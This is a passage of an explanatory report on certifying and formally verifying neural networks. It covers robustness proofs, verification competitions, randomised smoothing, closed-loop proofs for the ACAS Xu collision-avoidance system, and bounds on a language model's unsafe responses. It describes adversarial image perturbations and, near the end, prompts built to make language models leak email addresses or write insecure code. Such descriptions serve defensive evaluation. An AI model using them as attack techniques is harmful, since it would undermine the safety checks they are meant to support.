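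American work has addressed higher assurance levels, but only as research. In a July 2026 report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), engineers at the GE companies, apply the Overarching Properties to a Level A AI system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. The word "Towards" in the title suggests that the method is unfinished. Another FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), covers work that ended in 2024 and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify these technologies with confidence.

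### Does the reason have to come from a designer?

Builders trusted oak beams long before anyone understood wood. Today graders inspect each timber for knots and for the slope of its grain, laboratories break samples of each grade, and structural engineers add a safety margin. These steps support a strong claim that a floor will hold, even though no one designed the wood. The claim rests on a regular connection between features a grader can observe and the load at which a beam breaks.

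Donnell also defines first principles without mentioning a designer, only in terms of inherent characteristics with a predictable response. Aviation is also more flexible than the practice of tracing code suggests. Holloway explains that a product needs to have the three properties only when the developer seeks approval. Daw and Holloway mention a project on uncrewed aircraft that used a physical model instead of traditional requirements to define the intended behaviour.

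A critic can answer that intent enters as soon as somebody uses the oak. An architect sets a load, and a builder installs a beam of a grade rated for that load under a standard. The chain from requirement to part is intact but stops at the beam, since nobody asks what a single fibre is for. This answer is correct, but it changes the premise, because the chain now has to reach only a level at which some known regularity applies, rather than the smallest parts. For timber and metals that level is the whole beam or rod. Nobody has yet established such a level for a trained network, and the case of the molten solder shows that knowing one property of a material is not enough.

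### Does there have to be a reason at all?

Holloway imagines an oracle named Quinn whose every statement is true. If Quinn confirms that a product has Intent, Correctness and Innocuity, a regulator can approve it without knowing who built it, how they built it, or even what the three words mean. Holloway uses this thought experiment to separate which properties justify approval from how anyone knows that a product has them. It also shows that explanations are valuable because people have no oracle and need insight into a product's development instead.

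For narrow questions, a proof can take Quinn's place. Suppose a small network has two inputs, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A computer can try all 65,536 possible pairs in a moment. If the output never exceeds a given limit, the check proves that the limit holds for every input, though it does not explain why, and it works wherever the weights came from. Trying every input is not feasible for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, because the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Mathematicians therefore look for proofs that cover many inputs at once, and these proofs do not depend on the purpose of any weight.

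A proof can make up for the missing design history of the weights, but it still needs a precise statement to prove. "The output never exceeds 1.5" is precise, but "the network finds every pedestrian" is not until somebody defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Durand and colleagues argue more directly that certification should judge the performance of the whole system and does not require a deeper understanding of the network's inner layers. They choose not to open what they call the black box, and compare this to the way engineers qualify hardware. In their illustrative analysis of an automated landing, a failure to detect the runway may occur once in 10,000 approaches, because safety layers and other conventional subsystems limit and monitor the network's output. By the rule of three, about 30,000 representative approaches without a failure would support that figure. The same analysis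 permits an erroneous pitch angle only once in a billion approaches, which would take three billion approaches to support. Understanding is unnecessary when the permitted failure rate is high enough to test, so the objection concerns claims about rates too low to test.

### Four cases

The objection is easier to judge against particular objects, some with a designer behind them and some without.

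Engineers can give strong assurance about a steel rod in a bridge even though nobody assigned a purpose to any atom or crystal in it. An engineer chose the rod's alloy and thickness for a purpose, and its composition and treatment determine how it will respond to a load. Strong assurance therefore doesn't require a purpose for every part, and critics of neural networks cannot rest their case only on the fact that no weight has an assigned purpose. They also have to argue that nothing comparable to metallurgy connects how a network is built and trained to how it behaves.

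Suppose a fire destroys the source code and documents for a railway signalling program, leaving only the machine instructions that the computer runs. Every instruction once had a traceable purpose, but a reviewer who looks for traces now finds none and has to reject the program. Suppose also that a second copy survives elsewhere with its documents and passes review. The two copies contain the same instructions and will behave identically, so the second is no safer than the first, although the reviewer knows more about it.

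The signalling program is the case that most damages the objection as critics usually phrase it. The program has a complete design history, but that history adds nothing to its assurance once nobody can consult it. Conversely, a component with no design history should be able to have strong assurance if people learn enough about it by other means. Engineers faced with a program like this can study the instructions and work out what they do, or decline to trust it and build protection around it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers developed methods of the second kind years ago, for what the field calls software of uncertain pedigree.

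The third case is a network that nobody trained. A car has two sensors that each estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle, and its braking system must use the smaller estimate. An engineer can write this rule directly as weights. One neuron has weights of 1 and 0 and passes on the first estimate. Another has weights of 1 and −1 and outputs the first estimate minus the second, or zero if the difference is negative. The network's output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. With estimates of 30 and 20 metres, the neurons give 30 and 10, and the output is 20. With estimates of 20 and 30 metres, they give 20 and 0, and the output is 20.

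Each of the six weights has a purpose that a reviewer can trace to the requirement. Researchers have written compilers that similarly turn longer, though still small, programs into the weights of a network built like a language model. A formula made of weighted sums can therefore have as much design intent as any other program, so the objection cannot apply to weights in general.

Finally, suppose that the developers train this network further on recorded drives in which the second sensor happened to read about 10% short. Training reduces the error by changing the second neuron's weight from −1 to −1.1. With estimates of 30 and 20 metres, that neuron now gives 30 − 22 = 8, and the output is 22. In a car whose second sensor is accurate, the braking system will treat an obstacle 20 metres away as if it were 22 metres away. The network no longer meets its requirement, although nobody decided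 to change its behaviour in this way.

The network can still be assured even though one training step has removed the design intent from that weight. Anyone who reads the six weights can see that the output is now the smaller of the first estimate and 1.1 times the second. The output therefore never exceeds the smaller estimate by more than 10%, and a designer could add a 10% margin to the braking distance. Nobody can work out the effect of training this way in a network with billions of weights, all of which have moved a little. The weights of both networks now come from training, so the difference between them is in what people can find out.

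### What is left of the objection

The four cases show that the lack of design intent matters because it affects what developers know. It does not by itself prevent strong assurance, but it removes the usual source of the knowledge that assurance needs. Developers of a trained network therefore cannot rely on tracing for confidence as developers of conventional software do.

Even if researchers understood a pedestrian detector completely, they would still need a correct and complete specification of what counts as a pedestrian. A conventional programmer would also lack one, and Salay and colleagues suspect that this is why such tasks call for machine learning. They recommend conventional programming wherever developers can specify a function fully, and partial specifications elsewhere.

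Defenders of each proposed foundation for a safety claim have to answer a different part of the objection. Those who rely on proofs about a fixed network reject the premise that strong assurance needs an explanation. They have to show that certainty about a stated property is enough without an explanation, and that the property is worth having.

Statistical learning bounds and laws of training challenge the premise that the reasoning must go from a requirement down to the part. They would serve the same purpose for networks that metallurgy serves for the rod, so they have to be as dependable as metallurgy under the conditions of actual use and for the particular failure that matters.

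Researchers who read mechanisms out of the weights can accept that a safety claim must be justified by how the network's parts work. They then have to show that they can reconstruct the trace from requirements to weights, which training doesn't produce, and that the reconstruction leaves out nothing important. Mohseni and colleagues judged that nobody had yet proved interpretability methods complete enough for this, and found that designers mainly used the methods to improve networks.

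Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy requires them to concede all three premises about the network. They place the reason in the conventionally engineered components around it, which have requirements, specifications and designers.

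## Proving that a network's output is stable around a given input

A test shows how a network classifies one photograph, but a proof can extend that result to every photograph that differs from the first by less than a stated amount, using only the network's weights. Researchers have worked on such proofs mostly for image classifiers, because a change too small for a person to see can make one misclassify an image. In one case, such a change caused a network to classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

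### Local robustness and a small example

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Write f_j(x) for the score of class j on input x, and suppose the network assigns class c to a particular input x₀. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j and every x whose numbers each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε.

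If the colour values in a picture run from 0 to 255, a radius of 2/255 allows each value to change by up to two steps. Even a small picture has too many altered versions within that radius to test them all.

A network with two inputs is enough to show how a proof works. It has two neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose y is the correct class's score minus the only other class's score. At the point (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and y is 1, so the network classifies the point correctly. The proof must show that y stays above 0 when both inputs change slightly.

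If each input can move by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum x₁ + x₂ then lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and y must lie between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. This method, called interval arithmetic, proves the claim for infinitely many inputs with about as much computation as running the network twice.

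If each input can move by 0.4, interval arithmetic cannot prove the claim, although the claim is still true. Now h₁ lies between 0.7 and 2.3, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 1.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.3. Interval arithmetic therefore puts y between −0.6 and 2.3. The lower bound of −0.6 combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, but no single input produces both, because the smallest h₁ requires x₁ to be 0.6 and the largest h₂ requires it to be 1.4.

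### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation avoids this mistake by writing each bound as a weighted sum of the inputs, so that x₁ has the same value wherever it appears. The difficulty is a neuron like h₂, whose total may be positive or negative. Its output follows a bent line, flat up to zero and then rising. If the total z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, a straight line from one end of the bent line to the other always lies on or above it:

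ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For h₂, l is −0.3 and u is 1.3, so h₂ ≤ 0.8125(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3). Since h₁ is always positive here, it equals x₁ + x₂, and therefore

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.8125(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3) = 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.24375

Both weights are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are smallest, at 0.6 and 0.1. Its value there is 0.05, so the claim holds, though the proof leaves only a small margin.

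In a deeper network, a program replaces every undecided neuron with straight lines above and below it, and substitutes backwards layer by layer until the output's lower bound is one weighted sum of the inputs. The lower line may have any slope between 0 and 1, and good programs adjust these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. Each replacement loses some accuracy, and the losses accumulate through the layers. Even in the small example, the method fails when the inputs can move by 0.45:

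| Each input may move by | Lowest y by interval arithmetic | Lowest y by linear bounds | True lowest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The claim itself becomes false at 0.5, because the input (1, 0) makes both neurons equal to 1 and y equal to 0.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound settles the cases that the bounds leave open by considering a neuron's possible states separately. For a movement of 0.4, h₂ can be either active or inactive. If h₂ is active, meaning that x₁ − x₂ is positive, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If h₂ is inactive, its output is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.7. So y is at least 0.2 everywhere. The same split proves the claim for a movement of 0.45.

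Researchers call a program that does this a verifier. It first computes bounds on the network's output over the whole region and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it picks an undecided neuron, splits the region into the part where the neuron is active and the part where it is inactive, and bounds each part again. It drops the parts it has proved and splits the others further. Meanwhile it searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property, and stops if it finds one.

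Each split also adds a condition that can tighten the bounds. When h₂ is inactive, x₂ is at least as large as x₁, which is at least 0.6, so y is at least 1.2 rather than 0.7. If the network has only a few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead, but this works badly for an image with thousands of inputs.

Interval arithmetic and linear bounds are sound, meaning they never prove a false property. They are not complete, because they can fail to settle a property however long they run. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is both sound and complete, because it can split the problem into parts until every neuron has a fixed state in each part. The network is then a weighted sum within each part, and standard methods find its exact minimum. Random testing can find a counterexample, but it is not sound, because failing to find one does not prove the property.

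A complete verifier can need a great deal of computation, because each undecided neuron can double the number of cases to check. With 300 undecided neurons, there can be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. A verifier is useful at this scale only if its bounds settle large groups of cases early.

### Why no method is fast on every network

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that settles every case quickly would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method for any of these problems, and most experts believe that none exists.

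The proof encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as a network. The puzzle is to determine whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of which joins three variables with "or". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or not c" fails only when a is 0, b is 0 and c is 1. A neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the seven others. One neuron per condition can therefore count the failures, and two more per variable can detect any input that is neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that searches for an input of 0s and 1s with no failures is solving the puzzle.

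This result concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Verifiers routinely solve disguised puzzles of up to 100 variables within competition time limits. Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, turns a network into one that behaves identically but has more undecided neurons and is harder to verify.

### The verification competition

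Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) gives the rules and results of one round. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. If two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a counterexample had to produce it, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network.

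The organisers grouped related instances into benchmarks and scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. Participants voted 16 benchmarks into the regular track, and another nine made up the extended track.

Despite the penalty, a tool that guesses gains points on average if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. One false proof in sixteen is too many for a safety claim, so a high score is weak evidence that a tool is sound.

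Seven tools finished, and α,β-CROWN won. It uses linear bounds and branch and bound, and was developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. It scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600 points on the regular track, followed by NeuralSAT (1,430.2), PyRAT (1,228.4), CORA (987.2), NNV (796.4), nnenum (740.3) and SobolBox (593.3). α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances (95%), with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

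That share depends heavily on the choice of problems. Two-fifths of the regular instances came from one benchmark, whose networks have about 4,000 weights each. The winner's results varied widely across the two tracks:

| 2025 benchmark | Weights per network | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
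| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The differences depend on more than network size. The 18 problems for VGG-16, an older image network, include some in which only a single pixel may change. Vision transformers, which share their basic layout with language models, are much smaller than VGG-16 but contain operations that a few straight lines approximate poorly. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also excluded pictures for which a simple method could prove stability, so the 64.5% success rate is for harder cases.

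Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the next round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The regular track grew to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, partly because it took in problems from the previous extended track. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances (94%). On the CIFAR-100 benchmark it solved 160 of 200, up from 129 the year before, though the organisers may have sampled different images. On the vision transformers it solved 123 of 200, down from 125.

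A newcomer called Vibecheck came second. Its makers, at Stony Brook University, had an AI coding tool write it over two months. It solved 3,108 instances, and the organisers marked none of its answers wrong.

The organisers can check a counterexample but have no direct way to check a proof. In 2026 a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties in the vision transformer benchmark and received full marks, far ahead of the overall winner. The benchmark's designers had already removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs deserve some suspicion, but nobody refuted any of them. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring each tool to output its proof in a form that others can check.

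### Rounded numbers

Verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A common format, with 32 bits per number, keeps about seven significant digits. In that format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. A neuron that adds 16,777,216, then 1, then −16,777,216 therefore gets 0, but it gets 1 if it adds the two large numbers first. Graphics processors add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

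The differences are normally tiny, but they matter when a margin is close to zero. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, which they had not seen in earlier rounds. They therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one in a million.

The two scoring rules gave very different results on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Under the strict rule, Kaulen and colleagues credited α,β-CROWN with counterexamples to all 50 properties and CORA with proofs of 18 of them, although a property cannot have both a valid proof and a counterexample. Under the tolerant rule, CORA's 18 proofs counted as errors and lost it 2,700 points. On CIFAR-100, NNV had the best strict score with 190 claimed proofs, but the tolerant rule counted 19 of them as errors.

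The organisers' rules for 2026 required the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the output violated the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool that reported the counterexample kept its points, but the counterexample did not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because their reference computer also rounds, and the result in a borderline case can depend on the machine.

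An engineer who needs a proof about a real device can deal with rounding in two ways. One is to use a verifier that accounts for it at every step, as PyRAT's developers say theirs does on ordinary processors. The other is to prove a larger margin than necessary. If rounding can shift y by at most 0.001, a proof that y is at least 0.2 guarantees that y is at least 0.199 on the device. This requires establishing the 0.001 limit for the whole network on that device.

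### How many pictures today's networks can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used certified training to bring six image classifiers to the best standard he could reach. Certified training adds the verifier's bounds to the error that training reduces, which moves the weights towards values that make the network easier to verify. The developer deliberately shapes the weights for a safety property but still does not choose any individual weight.

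On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best of these networks at a radius of 2/255 classified 83.5% of unaltered test pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. At a radius of 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best result at a radius of 1/255 was 41.9% correct and 28.4% certified. Ordinary classifiers, trained without regard to proof, get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 right, so obtaining the guarantee lowers accuracy considerably.

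The computation also took a long time. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them. Those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

### Randomised smoothing

For larger networks, researchers often use randomised smoothing, which ignores the network's inner workings. It builds a new classifier from the original network. To classify a picture, the new classifier adds random noise to many copies of it, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how much the picture can be altered without changing that answer.

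The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every colour value. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the most frequent answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable falls below with probability p. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A, and using this bound gives the simpler form R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Distance means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.

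Suppose the network answers "dog" on 90% of the noisy copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, in the worst case all the other answers lie beyond a flat boundary 1.28σ from the picture. If the picture is moved straight towards that boundary by less than 1.28σ, more than half of its noisy copies still fall on the "dog" side. The certified radius is therefore 1.28σ, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5.

The formula is a theorem, but nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. Developers estimate it by sampling, using the same arithmetic as for a test record with no failures. Suppose the network gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies of an input. At 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8 times the noise level, however robust the network is. Certifying a radius of five times the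 noise level would require the same answer on about 24 million copies.

Raising the confidence of a certificate takes far fewer extra samples than enlarging its radius. If developers accept a false certificate only once in a billion pictures instead of once in a thousand, the cap on the radius with the same 100,000 copies falls only from 3.81σ to 3.53σ. This test also avoids most of the problems with tests of real use, because the theorem concerns only the noise, which the developer chooses. The samples are therefore representative by construction, and they are independent apart from any flaw in the random-number generator.

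Computing this certificate is slow because the network has to run many times for each picture. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using a second network to remove the noise before classifying each copy.

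That radius allows a single colour value to change by half of its full range. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, each can change by only a third of one brightness step. The figure is therefore hard to compare with the CIFAR-10 figures, which allow every value to change by two or eight steps at once.

### What a certificate covers

A verifier's proof holds however the weights were produced, so for a stated property around a stated input, it fully answers the objection that trained weights have no design intent. It also proves that the result for a tested image holds for untested images near it, which a test cannot do.

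The value of proving local robustness is harder to defend. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is locally robust everywhere, at any radius. Certified accuracy excludes this case only because people have labelled the test pictures. The pictures from a car's camera have no labels. The car's computer could in principle run a sufficiently fast verifier on each one, but the proof would show only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

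Each certificate also covers only small changes to one picture. Proofs for 10,000 test photographs cover 10,000 small regions, and the next frame from the camera will almost certainly lie outside all of them, because a slight movement of the car changes many pixels by more than two brightness steps. If the test pictures are representative of real use, a certified accuracy of 66% still suggests that about 66% of new pictures would have the same protection. But this is a statistical inference from a sample, with all the limits of testing.

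The distance between two images is a poor measure of whether they show the same thing. A pedestrian who turns sideways is still a pedestrian, but the turn alters thousands of pixels, so no certificate of this kind covers it. Researchers have tried to define the region by realistic changes instead. The MetaRoom benchmark in the competition tests whether an indoor robot's classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves, by as little as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. The proof then covers whatever that network can generate, which may not match the handwriting people produce.

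These proofs don't cover situations missing from the developers' collection. If nobody photographed a wheelchair user at night, there is no picture to build a region around, and enlarging the regions around other pictures will not reach that case. A proof that covers such cases has to start from a range of inputs that somebody defines in advance. That is practical for an aircraft controller with five input numbers, but much harder for a camera or a language model.

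## Proving properties over a whole operating range

The aircraft controller with five inputs is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that monitors other aircraft near a drone and tells the drone which way to turn. Researchers often try out new verifiers on it because those five physical quantities describe every situation it can meet. A proof can therefore cover a whole range of those quantities, not just the inputs near a tested example.

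### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu began as a table of the best advice for each combination of sensor readings. The table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained neural networks to imitate it in less than three megabytes.

Each network receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: carry on, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left, or turn strongly right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 weights.

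The paper that proved verification NP-complete, Katz, Barrett and colleagues' *Reluplex* (2017), also checked ten properties of these networks:

| Property | Networks with a proof | Networks with a counterexample | Networks unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "carry on" stays below a set limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Similar situation: "carry on" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
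| Intruder directly ahead: the advice is never "carry on" (two properties, 42 networks each) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Six properties of one network each | 4 | 1 | 1 |

One of the six, for example, requires a strong right turn whenever the intruder is near and approaching from the left. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. Verifiers have improved greatly since then, and α,β-CROWN earned a full score on these networks in 2025.

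The single counterexample in the last row was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same fault, and the remedy was to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the second row arose because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "carry on" last even when the intruder is far away. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the property was wrong rather than the networks. People did not get the requirements right at the first attempt, even with only five physical inputs.

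### From good advice to no collisions

None of the ten properties mentions a collision. Each concerns a single run of one network, while a real encounter involves a new piece of advice every second and an aircraft that takes time to turn. Engineers call whatever a controller steers the plant, and they call a proof about controller and plant together closed-loop verification. It usually works like this:

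1. Choose a set of starting states, such as every position and speed the aircraft might have when the system switches on.
2. Compute a set that contains every output the network can give for those states, using bounds like those for images.
3. Put both sets into the equations of motion to get a set that contains every state the plant can be in one control step later.
4. Check that this set avoids the unsafe states, and repeat from step 2 with the new set.

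The sets have to be a little too large, since a set that left out a reachable state could hide a collision. The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a cart stands 1 to 2 metres to the right of a mark, and every second a controller moves it half of the remaining distance. Interval arithmetic first finds that the controller moves the cart by 0.5 to 1 metre. It then pairs the nearest starting position with the largest move and concludes that the cart may already have reached the mark:

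| Seconds | True position (metres from the mark) | Position by interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −1.5 to 1.875 |

If a wall stands one metre to the left of the mark, the proof fails at the third second, although the cart never crosses the mark. After ten seconds the computed interval is 58 metres wide, while the true range is one millimetre. Linear bounds give this cart's exact range, but real systems follow curves, which straight lines only approximate, so each step leaves some excess width that carries into the next.

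Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards to avoid this growth. They started from every possible near collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation, and computed which states one second earlier could lead there. They repeated this until no such states remained or they reached one where the aircraft were still out of the system's range, about 18 kilometres apart. They also rounded each state to a grid point before giving it to the network, so they only had to run the network on each grid point instead of analysing its weights.

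Bak and Tran made assumptions that favoured the system. Sensors were perfect, the drone followed advice exactly and at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. The search still found near collisions within a minute, and these also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding. In one, the drone was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

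Bak and Tran then tried narrower conditions. They proved the rounded system safe for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour, close to the speed of sound) by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another near collision. The proof also covers only the system with the rounding step, so an engineer relying on it would have to build that step into the aircraft.

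The search found failures that simulation would probably have missed. The original evaluation used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size with random starting conditions. When the aircraft were changing relative height, the batches averaged 0.07 near collisions each, so a single batch would find none about 93% of the time. These rates are a poor guide to real traffic, because the random encounters do not match the mix that aircraft actually meet. But they show that 1.5 million trials can easily miss failures, even in a system with only seven inputs.

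### What the tools can prove in 2026

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition shows how far closed-loop proofs now reach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks and the results of four tools on them. The systems are small, and no controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The largest plants have 12 changing quantities, such as an aircraft's position, speed and rotation.

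| Benchmark | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 5 seconds | All four tools proved a safe distance, in 0.1 to 3 seconds |
| Quadrotor climbs to a height and stays there | 5 seconds | One tool proved it in 33 seconds, another in 58 minutes, a third failed |
| Simple model of a flying aeroplane | 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation |
| Cart that balances a pole | 10 seconds | One tool proved it after shrinking each starting range to 40% |
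| Spacecraft docking under a speed limit | 40 seconds | One tool proved it after halving the range of starting speeds; none settled it in full |

At least one tool settled each of the other benchmarks, though the tools simplified the pilot's choices on one of them. The longest proof that covered all of a benchmark's starting states ran to 20 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems barely changed from 2025.

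The failures happen because the sets grow. The cart's controller acts 50 times a second, so a proof covering ten seconds must pass through the network 500 times. The spacecraft's simulated flights look stable, but the computed set of its possible positions grows enormously. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the safety rule, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance. The tool that failed on the quadrotor could prove the property only after its developers made each starting range 100 times narrower.

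Training can make a controller easier to verify. One benchmark compares two networks that steer the same robot past an obstacle, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on sets of possible states instead of single states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to prove the ordinary network safe and two seconds to prove the other safe.

### The plant model is part of the claim

A closed-loop proof combines a theorem about the weights with a model of the plant. If the model is wrong, the theorem remains true but may not apply to the real machine.

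The competition's pendulum benchmark shows how sensitive the result can be to assumptions. The network reads the pendulum's angle every 0.05 seconds and holds its command until the next reading. Three tools proved that this controller meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only treat the network as reacting continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails the requirement. Similarly, in a benchmark where a network advises pilots to climb or descend, two tools proved one scenario safe if the pilot always responds with moderate acceleration, but found a near collision if the pilot always chooses the least helpful acceleration that the advice allows.

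Some of the models are also very different from any real device. The pendulum has no friction and a gravitational acceleration of 1 (on Earth it is about 9.8 m/s²), and the aeroplane's equations treat all the aerodynamic forces as part of the controls. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing tools, but an engineer certifying a real aircraft would have to replace the equations and check the new ones in flight.

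Such checks rely on physical first principles. An aircraft's turn rate varies smoothly with a few measurable quantities, so flight tests at some speeds support predictions at the speeds between them. The theorem then extends this physical knowledge to the network's decisions. The model's assumptions about other people lack this support, because no law of physics makes an intruder aircraft fly straight or a pilot respond promptly. Only records of real encounters can show how often they do.

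The model is much harder to write when the network's input comes from a camera. The equations for ACAS Xu turn a position into five numbers, but nobody has equations that turn a street in the rain into every image a camera might record. Without them, step 2 has no set of inputs to work on.

### Bounds on a language model's response to one prompt

A language model has no operating range in this sense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts only ten tokens long, and no physical quantity puts them in order. For any single prompt, however, the model defines a probability for every possible response, and a program can add up these probabilities.

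*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, December 2025, since revised) does this with a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. The probability of a partial response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The program repeatedly picks the most probable unfinished response and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. A checker labels each complete response as a pass or a failure. The checker can be any program that reads only the response and always gives the same verdict on the same text.

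At every stage, the tree gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a response passes. Suppose a prompt asks for somebody's private email address. The model refuses with probability 0.55, which passes, and gives a response containing the address with probability 0.25, which fails. The program has not yet examined the responses that make up the remaining 0.20, so the probability of a pass is between 0.55 and 0.75. These limits are sound because the probabilities of all the branches always sum to 1. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order of exploration resolves every response above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

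The evaluation covered five models with 4 to 70 billion weights and three kinds of failure: revealing an address from a leaked set of company emails, completing C or C++ code insecurely, and writing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, each combining an ordinary request with instructions meant to provoke a failure. A prompt counted as safe if the probability of a pass was at least 0.9, risky if it was lower, and open if the limits on that probability did not settle the question.

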